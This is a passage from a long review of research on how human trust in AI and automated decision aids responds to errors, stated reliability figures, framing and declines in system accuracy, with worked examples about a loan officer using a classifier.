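| Perfection | 0 | −2.25 | 100% |
| Stated reliability of 80% | +0.2 | −1.8 | 90% |
| Her own accuracy of 70% | +0.3 | −1.575 | 84% |

A person who expects 80% accuracy is disappointed by a classifier that delivers it, and to someone who is right 70% of the time, a classifier that is right 80% of the time seems worse than working alone. Both of these odd-looking results follow from judging each recommendation separately, because each error then gets the extra weight before any success can offset it. A person who judged only the year-end total would be satisfied with 80% in the first case and 70% in the second. An experimenter who asks for a rating after every recommendation might therefore see more loss aversion than one who asks once at the end.

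#### How a frame could move the reference point

A loan officer who reads that a classifier is "80% correct" may start from zero and see 100 recommendations as 80 gains. If she reads that it is "20% wrong", she may start from perfection and see the same recommendations as 20 losses. Loss aversion would lead her to weight each loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain, so the 20 losses would count as 45 and the classifier would look better when described as "80% correct". The usual formula for probability weighting predicts that it would look better when described as "20% wrong".

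This explanation depends on the wording setting the reference point. If she instead compares the classifier with her own accuracy, or works out that both wordings state the same reliability, the frame should make no difference. The shift in reference point also accounts for most of the predicted gap. Even someone who weights gains and losses equally would score the classifier at +80 in one frame and −20 in the other, and loss aversion only widens the gap to +80 and −45. A framing effect in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence for loss aversion.

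### What happens to trust after a success or an error

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured trust after every recommendation. They showed 150 pictures to 75 adults, for two seconds each, then gave them an unrelated writing task. In each of 40 trials, participants then saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. A decision aid recommended one of the two, and participants made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then marked their trust in the aid on a line, and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100.

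The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how reliable it was. They earned a bonus of $1 to $5 based on their performance, so bad advice could cost them money.

The table gives the average change in trust for each combination of answers. Two other combinations were too rare to analyse.

| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Change in trust |
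|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A fair comparison should vary only the aid's recommendation. When people were wrong both before and after the recommendation, an error by the aid lowered trust by 4.2 points and a success raised it by 1.6, a ratio of 2.6. When they were right both times, the drop was 3.7 points and the gain 1.2, a ratio of 3.1. Both differences were significant (p < .001). Yang and colleagues discarded changes more than three standard deviations from the average, which may have removed some of the largest drops.

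Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry, but with very few errors. Yang and colleagues describe one from 1992 in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. A pump failed twice in 50 trials, and trust rose slowly but fell sharply after each failure. The picture experiment shows that the asymmetry can persist even when the machine is wrong on 12 trials out of 40.

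Trust can rise over time even if each error lowers it more than each success raises it, because most machines succeed more often than they fail. If trust rises by 1.4 points after a success and falls by 4.2 after an error, it stays level when the machine is right 75% of the time and rises when the machine is right more often. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a similar result from a computer simulation. Each failure had more weight than each success, but total losses of trust stayed below total gains in every scenario, partly because the simulated teams could also repair trust.

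#### Errors that cost nothing

The rest of the table makes loss aversion a less likely explanation for the ratios of 2.6 and 3.1, even though they are close to 2.25.

When the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points among people whose first and final answers were both right, even though the error lost them nothing. It fell by 4.2 points among people whose answers were wrong both times, who would have been wrong without the aid too. If people reacted only to gains and losses relative to their own unaided answers, neither error should have changed their trust. Trust also rose by 1.6 points when people ignored a correct recommendation and so gained nothing from it. This was not significantly different from the 1.9-point rise when they followed one and got the answer right (p = .29).

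Harm did seem to matter somewhat. Among people whose first answer was right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they stayed right (p = .01). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid's advice was equally bad in both cases. But trust fell about three-quarters as much when the bad advice did no harm, and the difference between the two drops may overstate the effect of harm. People chose whether to follow the advice, and they may have followed it on trials when they trusted the aid most, so their trust had more room to fall.

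A success also raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2, p < .001). This fits the idea that people compare the aid with themselves, because the aid corrected them when their answer was wrong and only agreed with them when it was right. But surprise could also explain the difference, since people who disagree with the aid have more reason to think it is wrong.

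Other experiments find larger changes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction tasks. On a material-delivery task, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot succeeded, then dropped to 57.0 after it failed. The drop was 1.7 times as large as the rise. But the robot showed a happy face when it succeeded, and the failure came after the success, so neither change reflects the robot's performance alone.

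### Putting money at stake

Several teams have tested loss aversion more directly by varying whether people choosing between a machine and a human stand to gain or lose money. Their results conflict.

In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) let people delegate a decision task to a human or an AI assistant. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human, even when they had seen the AI do better. When participants instead started with money and lost some of it for poor performance, they delegated to the two at similar rates. This pattern held across tasks of differing complexity and different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to people being more aware of the situation when they face losses.

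In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) expected a similar result but found the reverse. They paid 200 students in Germany to do 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received €5 in cash and then faced an investment that might lose them €3 of it. These students could leave the investment decision to an algorithm with a 30% chance of loss or to a human expert with a 40% chance. The other half earned €2 and might gain another €3, with a 70% chance if they chose the algorithm and a 60% chance if they chose the expert.

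Both halves therefore faced the same possible payouts. Choosing the algorithm was worth €4.10 on average, and choosing the expert was worth €3.80. Yet 23% of the students facing a loss chose the expert, compared with 9% of those hoping for a gain (p = .007). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 24 percentage points, so the effect could be small.

Loss aversion alone does not predict this. In the loss group, the algorithm reduced the average loss from €1.20 to €0.90. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, that 30-cent saving should feel like a gain of about 68 cents, so these students should have been keener on the algorithm than those who stood to gain 30 cents. Bizer and colleagues suggest that losing money they had worked for felt more serious to the students, and that people avoid algorithms more when the consequences seem severe. This is plausible,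 but it supplements loss aversion with a separate claim about how people see algorithms.

Students facing a loss also read how often the algorithm and the expert failed, while students hoping for a gain read how often the two succeeded, so the result could come from the error frame, the threat of loss, or both. A third group could separate these explanations if it held €5, faced the same loss, and read that the algorithm offered a 70% chance of keeping all of it.

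The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. If the threat of loss made people pay more attention, as Bockstedt and Buckman propose, the German students should have noticed more readily that the algorithm was the better choice. In both experiments, however, the threat of loss made choices less lopsided. People who had strongly preferred the human lost that preference, and students who had overwhelmingly chosen the algorithm did so a little less. Perhaps a possible loss weakens whatever preference people start with, though neither experiment was designed to test this.

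Bizer and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, in which whether people faced gains or losses affected how they responded to human recommendations but not to computer-based ones. Studies therefore disagree about whether a threat of loss makes people less averse to machines, more averse, or neither.

None of this shows how much an error lowers trust. Bockstedt and Buckman measured delegation, and the German students made a single choice without rating their trust or seeing the algorithm fail. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) is also about reliance. Online workers looked for fake reviews with an AI's help, and the researchers raised the stakes by drawing on the workers' aversion to losing potential earnings. The workers used the AI's advice more appropriately when the stakes were higher. So the threat of a loss may change how carefully people use advice without changing what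 they think of its source.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) measured trust after a financial gain or loss. Participants whose automated adviser had invested successfully trusted it much more than those whose adviser's investment had failed (a difference of 1.25 standard deviations), and trust rose significantly after a success. But the difference between the groups combines the rise in trust after a success with the fall after a failure, so it cannot show which was larger.

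### Errors as surprises

A person who expects a machine to be right learns little when it is right and more when it is wrong. Statisticians can work out how much more with a Beta distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown rate. In this case, the belief works like a record of *a* successes and *b* errors, some of which the person may only have imagined before using the machine. Her estimate of its accuracy is the share of successes:

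$$m = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If *n* is the size of the whole record, *a* + *b*, another success changes the estimate by

$$\frac{a+1}{n+1} - \frac{a}{n} = \frac{1-m}{n+1}$$

and another error changes it by

$$\frac{a}{n+1} - \frac{a}{n} = -\frac{m}{n+1}$$

An error therefore moves the estimate *m*/(1 − *m*) times as far as a success does. Suppose the loan officer's belief is equivalent to nine successes and one error, so she expects 90% accuracy. Another success would raise her estimate to 10/11, or 90.9%, while an error would lower it to 9/11, or 81.8%. The error moves her estimate 9 times as far (8.2 points versus 0.9), even though she has no aversion to losses. With a record ten times as long, both changes would be about a tenth as large and the ratio would still be 9.

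The table compares this ratio with the one from loss aversion. The last column covers the case where people respond to surprise and also give errors 2.25 times the weight of successes.

| Expected accuracy | Loss aversion alone | Surprise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 2.25 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 9 | 20 |

At an expected accuracy of 70%, loss aversion and surprise predict almost the same ratio, so it is hard to distinguish them with an experiment at that level. The last column also matches the earlier example in which the loan officer compares each recommendation with a stated reliability of 80%. An error in that example was worth −1.8 and a success +0.2, a ratio of 9. Most of that ratio came from the expectation, because it would still have been 4 without any loss aversion.

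The explanations also differ in the long run. A person who responds only to surprise ends up with an accurate estimate. If a machine is right 90% of the time and she thinks so, nine small rises in her estimate cancel one large fall. If she also gives errors 2.25 times the weight of successes, her estimate sinks to 80%, where the rises and falls balance, and she keeps underestimating the machine however long she uses it. The same calculation for the AI in the tissue experiment, which was wrong 16.7% of the time, gives a long-run estimate of 31% wrong. The students who had read no figure guessed 22.3%, which lies between the accurate estimate and the loss-averse one. After only 60 samples, their guess may still have reflected what they believed at the start.

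#### A test with three levels of reliability

The picture experiment offers a partial test, because its aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials. If people expected their aid's real accuracy, drops in trust should have been about 2.3 times as large as rises at 70% accuracy and 9 times as large at 90%. Yang and colleagues found that the aid's reliability had no significant effect on the size of the changes. This counts against the Beta rule and fits better with a fixed weight on errors.

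The test is weaker than it looks, however. Nobody told the participants how reliable the aid was, so the three groups must have started with similar expectations and only gradually formed different ones. Even with fully formed expectations, the rule predicts that an error should lower the estimate by only 29% more at 90% than at 70%. With about 25 people in each group and such varied drops, the experiment could easily have missed that difference. The rule also predicts that a success should raise the estimate three times as much at 70% as at 90%. The researchers would probably have noticed a threefold difference, but not the smaller one expected while participants were still learning how reliable the aid was.

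The final ratings suggest that the changes in trust were not the same size throughout. The 70% group saw eight more errors than the 90% group. If each error in place of a success lowered trust by about 5 points, and the groups started level, they should have ended about 40 points apart. They ended 25 points apart, at 56.6 and 81.6. The changes may have shrunk as people gained experience, as the Beta rule predicts, or ratings near the top of the scale may have had little room to rise. Yang and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that an average person's trust stabilizes with repeated use. Fixed steps up and down would not produce that unless the machine was exactly at the break-even point.

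Bets on a robot give some evidence against the surprise account. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed people videos of a robot handling objects. After each video, they bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. A success just after a failure affected the bets as much as a success that followed no failure. The Beta rule predicts a larger effect after a failure, because the success is then less expected. Someone whose belief is equivalent to four successes and one error would raise her estimate of the robot's reliability by 3.3 points after a success, but by 4.8 points if an error had come first. A few bets against a coin toss might not reveal a difference that small.

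Violette and colleagues also found that dropping an object or freezing damaged trust more than picking the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place. Viewers took some of these mistakes for successes. Researchers therefore need to know what people count as an error before they can use either a fixed loss weight or the Beta rule to predict how trust will change.

### When successes move trust more than errors

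A fixed loss weight always makes errors count for more. The dot experiment by Li and Steyvers produced a case where successes counted for more. People had to judge from an AI's confidence score whether its answer was right. In the fitted model, their baseline trust *b* changed after each answer by

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha\,(g_t - v_t)$$

Here *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *v* is the chance the person had given that the AI would be right. The difference between them is the surprise. The learning rate α (not the α in the value function) determines how far a surprise of a given size moves trust. Li and Steyvers estimated one rate for the AI's errors and another for its successes.

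| The AI's confidence | Learning rate after an error | Learning rate after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Too low | 0.14 | 0.51 |

People learned about 1.6 times as fast from errors as from successes when the AI was overconfident, and about 3.6 times as fast from successes as from errors when it was underconfident. The two rates were closer when the AI's confidence scores were standard or reversed.

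Neither fixed loss aversion nor the simple Beta rule can explain this reversal. If people gave every error by the AI 2.25 times the weight of a success, the rate after errors should have been higher in both rows of the table. A person who followed the simple Beta rule would have equal rates for errors and successes, because the model already accounts for surprise. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from whichever outcome is most informative about how the AI's confidence is off. For an overconfident AI, they argue, this is a confident mistake.

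Their own settings make that example doubtful. When the overconfident AI was wrong, its score was usually near 50%, and only about one wrong answer in 70 came with a displayed score of 80% or more. Most participants would have seen at most one such mistake in 50 trials. They mainly had to learn that a score of 50% from this AI meant it was probably wrong.

The model may have produced part of the reversal. It assumes that people also learn by changing their sensitivity to the score, and that this change depends on how far the score is from 50%. After an answer with a score of 50%, only baseline trust can change. The overconfident AI's scores were near 50% when it was wrong, and the underconfident AI's were near 50% when it was right. The estimated rates for baseline trust were high after those same outcomes. The rates for sensitivity showed the opposite pattern. With the overconfident AI,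 they were 0.55 after successes and 0.05 after errors, and with the underconfident AI, they were 0.04 after successes and 0.49 after errors. Li and Steyvers could check this by simulating people who learn equally from errors and successes, fitting the model to their answers, and seeing whether the reversal still appears.

One form of loss aversion is still consistent with the reversal. Participants earned a cent for correctly judging whether the AI was right, so its errors did not in themselves cost them anything. People who trusted an overconfident AI too much missed the cent mainly when it was wrong, and people who trusted an underconfident AI too little missed it mainly when it was right. If they learned faster whenever they missed a cent, that could produce the same reversal. The reference point would then be the cent they hoped to earn, and the AI's record would matter only through its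 effect on their earnings.

A small change to the dot experiment could help separate these explanations. The AI was right half the time, and at an expected accuracy of 50% the Beta rule predicts equal changes in trust after errors and successes. Researchers could use standard scores, tell participants that the AI is right half the time, and ask for a trust rating after each answer. In one group, participants would lose a cent for every AI error and gain a cent for every AI success, whatever they had answered themselves. In another, the AI's performance would not affect their pay. If errors lowered trust more than successes raised it, but only in the group whose pay depended on the AI, surprise could not be the reason.

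## How expecting errors changes trust at the start

If errors lower trust mainly because they surprise people, designers could protect trust by preparing users for them. The usual advice is to lower users' expectations. But a loan officer who expects less of a classifier will probably trust it less on her first day. Lowering her expectations may also fail to protect her trust when the classifier makes an error, because expecting more errors doesn't necessarily change what she concludes from each one.

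### What people assume before they have any experience

In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) review research on workplace machines and conclude that people who have no information about a machine's performance commonly assume it is perfect. They suggest that hoping to benefit from a machine encourages this assumption. Their example is ChatGPT, whose answers many users trusted before learning that it sometimes invented references.

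In one experiment, most people deferred to a symptom checker they had never seen at work. Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, asked 494 US residents without medical training whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed professional care. A mock symptom checker then gave each person the opposite answer, and 78% switched to its advice. Of the 34 people who had been completely certain, 19 switched. The man had athlete's foot, and the researchers considered either answer acceptable, so switching did not mean ignoring strong evidence.

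In that experiment, people who were generally more inclined to trust technology gave the app higher trust ratings. In a US Army report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found the same link between general trust in technology and trust in a particular system.

Familiarity with AI has a less regular effect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The researchers measured this knowledge rather than assigning it, so another difference between the groups could explain the pattern. They did vary the description of the adviser's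 competence, which also affected people's answers.

### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema is psychologists' term for the belief that machines perform flawlessly. Lucas and colleagues use the term for an assumption people commonly make about unfamiliar machines. Other researchers treat it as a trait that varies between people, and suspect that people with a stronger schema lose more trust when a machine errs.

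*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) presents a two-part questionnaire to test this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) gives a sample statement from each part. The part on high expectations includes "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The part on all-or-none beliefs includes "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

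In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. Those with stronger all-or-none beliefs lost significantly more trust after errors, but those with higher expectations did not. Scores on the two parts were only weakly correlated, so many people must have scored high on one but not the other. Huber and colleagues conclude that the two are probably separate beliefs, and that the all-or-none part is the better measure of the schema. Gibson, a personnel psychologist, likewise notes that high expectations may be closer to a general tendency to trust machines.

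The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two beliefs were not shown to differ significantly. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* describes a newer questionnaire that did about as well as the original at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it, and whether they endorsed its use. None of these outcomes is a fall in trust after an error, so the newer work doesn't settle the question.

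#### Why lower expectations might not help

An example shows why the two beliefs could have such different effects. Suppose two loan officers both expect a classifier to be right 94% of the time. The first thinks of reliability as a matter of degree. Under the Beta updating rule, her belief carries as much weight as about 20 past recommendations, so one error lowers her estimate to 90%.

The second officer has all-or-none beliefs. She thinks a working classifier is right 99% of the time and a broken one 50% of the time, and she is 90% sure that this one works, so she too expects it to be right 94% of the time. But an error is 50 times as likely from a broken classifier as from a working one. After a single error, she is only 15% sure that it works, and the accuracy she expects falls to 57%.

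Now suppose the bank persuades both officers to expect 80% accuracy, and the second does so by becoming less sure that the classifier works.

| Officer's belief | Expected accuracy at the start | Expected accuracy after one error |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability is a matter of degree | 94% | 90% |
| It either works or is broken | 94% | 57% |
| Reliability is a matter of degree, told to expect less | 80% | 76% |
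| It either works or is broken, told to expect less | 80% | 51% |

The second officer starts with 14 points less confidence because of the lower expectation, and a single error still brings her close to trusting the classifier no more than a coin toss. To protect her trust, the bank would have to persuade her that a working classifier makes mistakes. Huber and colleagues measured this belief but didn't try to change it, so their result doesn't show whether a message can change it.

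### Four kinds of message

Advice to prepare people for errors can mean giving them very different messages. Suppose 20% of a bank's applicants are self-employed, and the classifier is wrong about 40% of them but only 15% of everyone else. Overall, it is wrong about 20% of applicants.

| Kind of message | Example | How a loan officer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A number | "The classifier is wrong on 20% of applications." | Compare its overall accuracy with her own |
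| A general warning | "The classifier can make mistakes." | Check its recommendations more carefully |
| When errors occur | "It is wrong on 40% of self-employed applicants and 15% of others." | Rely on herself more for self-employed applicants |
| Why errors occur | "We trained it on very few self-employed applicants." | Suspect errors with other applicants who were rare in the training data |

The first two messages apply equally to every application, so they can make her trust the classifier less or check it more, but they give her no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. General warnings had mixed effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

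An account of when the classifier makes errors can help her, but, like a confidence score, only if she does better than the classifier on the difficult cases. If she judges 70% of self-employed applicants correctly, using her own judgement on them raises her overall accuracy from 80% to 82%. The gain is small because only a fifth of applicants are self-employed.

Such a message might also weaken an all-or-none belief, since it describes a classifier that works properly and still makes errors on a known kind of case. Explaining why errors occur could do the same, and might also help with cases nobody thought to list. But an explanation usually doesn't include an error rate. For example, "We trained it on very few self-employed applicants" is true whether the classifier is wrong about 20% of them or 60%.

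### When the stated figure is too high or too low

An inaccurate reliability figure can give people false expectations of a system. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2016), Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested the effect of overstating or understating an automated system's reliability. Participants managed a simulated warehouse with help from a system that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some of them that it was 60% reliable, others 75%, and others 90%.

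Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that people in the 60% and 75% groups underestimated the system's reliability, while the 90% group estimated it more accurately.

Participants who read, accurately, that the system was 75% reliable still thought it was less reliable than that after watching it perform at 75%. Errors may be easier to remember than successes. If so, the inflated figure helped only because it cancelled a bias toward underestimating the system, and a designer who inflated a reliability figure would face the same objections as one who altered a classifier's confidence scores.

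The result also suggests that overstating a system's reliability need not lead to disappointment. People in the 90% group saw 25 errors in every 100 recommendations instead of the 10 implied by the stated figure, but they did not end up with a lower opinion of the system than people who had expected 25 or 40 errors. This fits the finding that high expectations alone did not predict a larger fall in trust, although Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants were estimating reliability, not rating their trust.

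### Describing a system's limits before people use it

In 2013, Beggiato and Krems studied what happens when drivers learn about a system's limits in advance. They had 51 people drive a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a set speed and a safe distance from the one ahead. One group read a correct description, including situations the system could not handle. Another read an idealised description that left those situations out, and a third read about problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of highway three times over six weeks.

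Trust rose steadily among drivers given a correct description of the system, but fell and did not recover among those given an idealised one. Drivers who had read about non-existent problems started with less trust, but theirs rose too. By the end, all three groups understood the system in much the same way, and drivers tended to forget problems they had never encountered.

Errors therefore did little lasting damage to trust when drivers knew about them beforehand. This is the clearest support for preparing people, and the drivers had read a description of when errors occur. A driver who has read that the system can fail in a certain situation can take a failure there as confirmation, without doubting the system elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that a reliability figure alone would have worked as well. It also had only about 17 drivers per group, and higher trust doesn't necessarily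 mean better decisions about when to take over.

Six years later, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett prepared people for an email assistant that tried to detect requests for meetings and was right only half the time. They tried an indicator of its accuracy, examples of how it worked, and a control that let users make it flag more or fewer messages. These techniques made people significantly more willing to accept the assistant.

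Increasing acceptance is a doubtful goal for a system that is wrong half the time. It may be reasonable here, because a user can dismiss a mistaken meeting suggestion in a second, but the same increase would be worrying for a classifier that detects disease. Kocielnik and colleagues also compared two versions with the same 50% accuracy, one designed to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses, and people judged the accuracy of the two very differently. As in the mine-detection study, people could not have known from the overall figure which kind of mistake to expect.

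### Explaining why a system errs

An explanation can also make people more forgiving than they should be. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which Cameron University students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. An automated aid indicated whether a soldier was present.

The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve the trust.

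Suppose a student is right about 80% of the pictures on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is right 90% of the time, it will be right in 69% of their disagreements, so an explanation that makes her follow it more often will help her. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, it will be right in 27% of their disagreements, and the same explanation will lead her to replace right answers with wrong ones.

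The students may have treated the explanation as an excuse. Almost any plausible cause makes an error seem less like a sign of general incompetence, even when errors are common. Adding the error rate would help people judge how much weight to give the explanation. Researchers could test this by giving some participants the explanation alone and others the explanation with the error rate, then counting how often each group accepts right and wrong recommendations.

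The finding that people started with high trust may not apply to everyone today. The students in 2003 were using an unfamiliar kind of aid, whereas many people now have personally seen AI make mistakes. The symptom-checker experiment suggests that initial deference was still common in 2021, when Kopka and colleagues collected their data. It doesn't show how people would have reacted to an error, because participants received only one piece of advice and never learned whether it was right.

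### How a system's name changes the response to failure

Designers can shape users' expectations by what they call a system, even without mentioning errors. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, had people predict students' first-year grades with the help of a computer forecast. They told half of the participants that the system was "algorithmic" and followed fixed rules, and the other half that it was an "AI" system that learned. Both groups saw the same forecasts over 12 rounds. The forecasts were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when the system was off by more than 20%.

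After the error, trust averaged 67.1 out of 100 among the roughly 143 people in the AI group and 57.1 in the algorithm group. The researchers report F = 3.85 with p < .001, but with a sample of 286, that F value would give p of about .05. The figure is probably a t value reported as an F. A t value of 3.85 would imply a standard deviation of about 22 points for individual ratings, while an F value of 3.85 would imply about 43, which is hardly possible on a scale of 0 to 100 with averages like these.

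Trust also recovered faster in the AI group, rising about 2.4 points a round compared with 1.6 in the algorithm group. Candrian and Scherer explain the difference with attribution theory, which describes how people judge the causes of events. If people think the cause of a failure is permanent, they expect the failure to happen again. On a seven-point scale, people in the algorithm group rated a similar error about 1.1 points more likely than people in the AI group did. People who expected a repeat were less satisfied with the system.

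That expectation was reasonable given what they had read, because a system that learns might correct a mistake that one with fixed rules would repeat in the same circumstances. The two groups read different descriptions as well as different names, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the word "AI".

A second experiment found a smaller difference. In it, 657 people forecast the prices of stocks or cryptocurrencies, and the system's sixth forecast was off by almost 20%. Trust after the error averaged 67.1 in the AI group and 62.7 in the algorithm group (p = .005). The difference remained when the researchers accounted for each person's trust just before the error, so higher initial trust does not fully explain it.

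Candrian and Scherer's evidence suggests that people were more forgiving when the task seemed hard. Trust after the error averaged 66.6 for cryptocurrencies, whose prices participants had been told were harder to predict, and 63.2 for stocks. The evidence is weaker for their claim that the difference between the AI and algorithm groups disappeared for cryptocurrencies, because the effect of the name did not vary significantly between the two markets (p = .122). In a third study, explaining the error removed the difference between the groups, which suggests that explanations can still matter for newer kinds of system.

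An AI label may have little effect before anything goes wrong. Kopka and colleagues showed some participants an icon representing AI on the symptom checker's screen and others a company logo. The icon did not significantly change trust ratings or how often people followed the advice (odds ratio 0.942, 95% interval 0.565 to 1.570). If 78% would have followed the advice with the logo, the interval corresponds to between 67% and 85% with the icon, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. An icon is also much easier to overlook than a description of how a system learns.

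It is unclear whether the forgiveness people show a system called "AI" improves trust calibration. The two systems in the grade experiment performed identically, so people in at least one group must have responded too strongly or too weakly to the error. A company could gain this forgiveness by calling a rule-based product "AI" without improving the product. The word's associations may also have changed since these experiments, as more people have seen AI systems repeat their mistakes.

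### How long the effect of a message lasts

What people read about a system before using it should affect their trust most in their first encounters with it. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes early trust in a new technology as vague and unstable, settling as people learn more. After 200 recommendations, for example, a loan officer has her own evidence about a classifier, so a sentence she read on the first day should have little effect on her trust.

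Experiments with clear feedback fit this account. In Li and Steyvers's dot task, people had largely corrected their first impressions of an AI's confidence scores after 50 judgements. The drivers took longer, but with experience their understanding of the cruise control converged within six weeks. Their trust did not converge in the same way, because it kept falling among those who had read the idealised description. A bad surprise may therefore keep affecting trust after people have learned how the system works.

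Low stated figures can also bias people's estimates for days. Barg-Walkow and Rogers followed participants for two days in one experiment and four in another. The group that had read "60%" underestimated the system's reliability throughout, while the group that had read "90%" gave estimates close to its real reliability after the first day. The groups differed little in how they used the system, so measuring only behaviour would have missed the lasting effect on their beliefs.

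People may also find it hard to keep separate expectations for several systems. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes into near-circles and ellipses with help from automated aids, each represented by its own avatar. When the students used a good aid (82% right) and a poor one (50% right) in separate sessions, they could learn how far to rely on each. When the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random, performance depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether its current suggestion was right. People who switch between several AI tools in a day may likewise need a reminder of each tool's limits when they use it.

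Outside the laboratory, expectations that are too low could last longer than those that are too high. A loan officer eventually sees the defaults on bad loans that a classifier recommended, but she doesn't find out whether the applicants she turned down against its advice would have repaid.

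## How trust responds when a system gets worse

The drivers in the cruise-control study learned the limits of a system that never changed, but some systems get worse. Suppose a bank trains its classifier while interest rates are low. Rates then rise, many applicants who would once have repaid default, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. After a capability drop like this, the loan officer should trust the classifier less. If her trust hardly changes, she may not have noticed the drop.

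### Telling one error from a decline

One wrong recommendation doesn't show that a system has got worse. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 recommendations. A loan officer who gives up on it after the first error has overreacted, but eight errors in 20 would be good reason to trust it less.

A user can spot a large drop in accuracy sooner than a small one. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a classifier's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 60%. Errors are eight times as common at 60% accuracy as at 95%, so one error should raise her estimate to 30%, and a second in a row should raise it to 77%. If the suspected fall is from 80% to 70%, errors become only 1.5 times as common, and two in a row should raise her estimate from 5% to just 11%.

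### Three measures of resilience

Researchers might call a person's trust resilient if it fell only a little, was still high at the end, or recovered. The same people can rank differently on these three measures.

Suppose two loan officers expect a classifier to be right 95% and 80% of the time, and each holds her belief as firmly as if she had seen 20 past cases. The classifier has got worse, and both now see it get 12 of 20 recommendations right. Under the Beta updating rule, they add these to the cases they already had in mind:

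$$\frac{19 + 12}{40} = 77.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{16 + 12}{40} = 70\%$$

If trust follows these estimates, the second officer's trust falls by 10 points and the first officer's by 17.5. The second officer's trust looks more resilient, but it is still lower than the first officer's and closer to the 60% accuracy they both saw.

Now suppose the bank repairs the classifier, and it gets 19 of the next 20 recommendations right.

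| | Officer who expected 95% | Officer who expected 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the drop | 77.5% | 70% |
| Size of the fall | 17.5 points | 10 points |
| Estimate after the repair | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Share of the fall recovered | 33% | 83% |

The second officer now looks more resilient on two measures, the fall and the recovery, although both officers follow the same rule. With 20 old cases and 20 new ones, each estimate moves halfway from its starting point to 60%, so the lower estimate falls less. After the repair, the first officer's estimate is more accurate because the classifier is back at 95%.

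If people who expect errors lose less trust when a system gets worse, their lower initial trust can explain the difference. To show that expecting errors also protects trust, researchers would have to find a smaller loss than the lower starting point predicts, or compare people who start with the same level of trust.

They would also need to know how firmly people held their first beliefs. A third officer who expects 80% accuracy as firmly as if she had seen 60 cases would lower her estimate only to 75%. Her trust would fall half as much as the second officer's and end up further from the truth. Someone who never checks the outcomes wouldn't lose any trust.

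Performance and trust can also move in opposite directions. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people chose moves with help from an AI that became much worse after 20 trials. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then rose to 33% over the five after that, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Among the 48 people whose earlier performance was good enough to analyse, about 8% got back to at least 90% of their starting level.

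The AI's decline had little effect on the answers people gave before seeing its advice, so the damage came mainly from the advice. Since the AI stayed bad, following it less often was one of the main ways to recover. A researcher who counted only how often people followed the AI could mistake the decrease for a failure of resilience.

### Gradual changes in reliability

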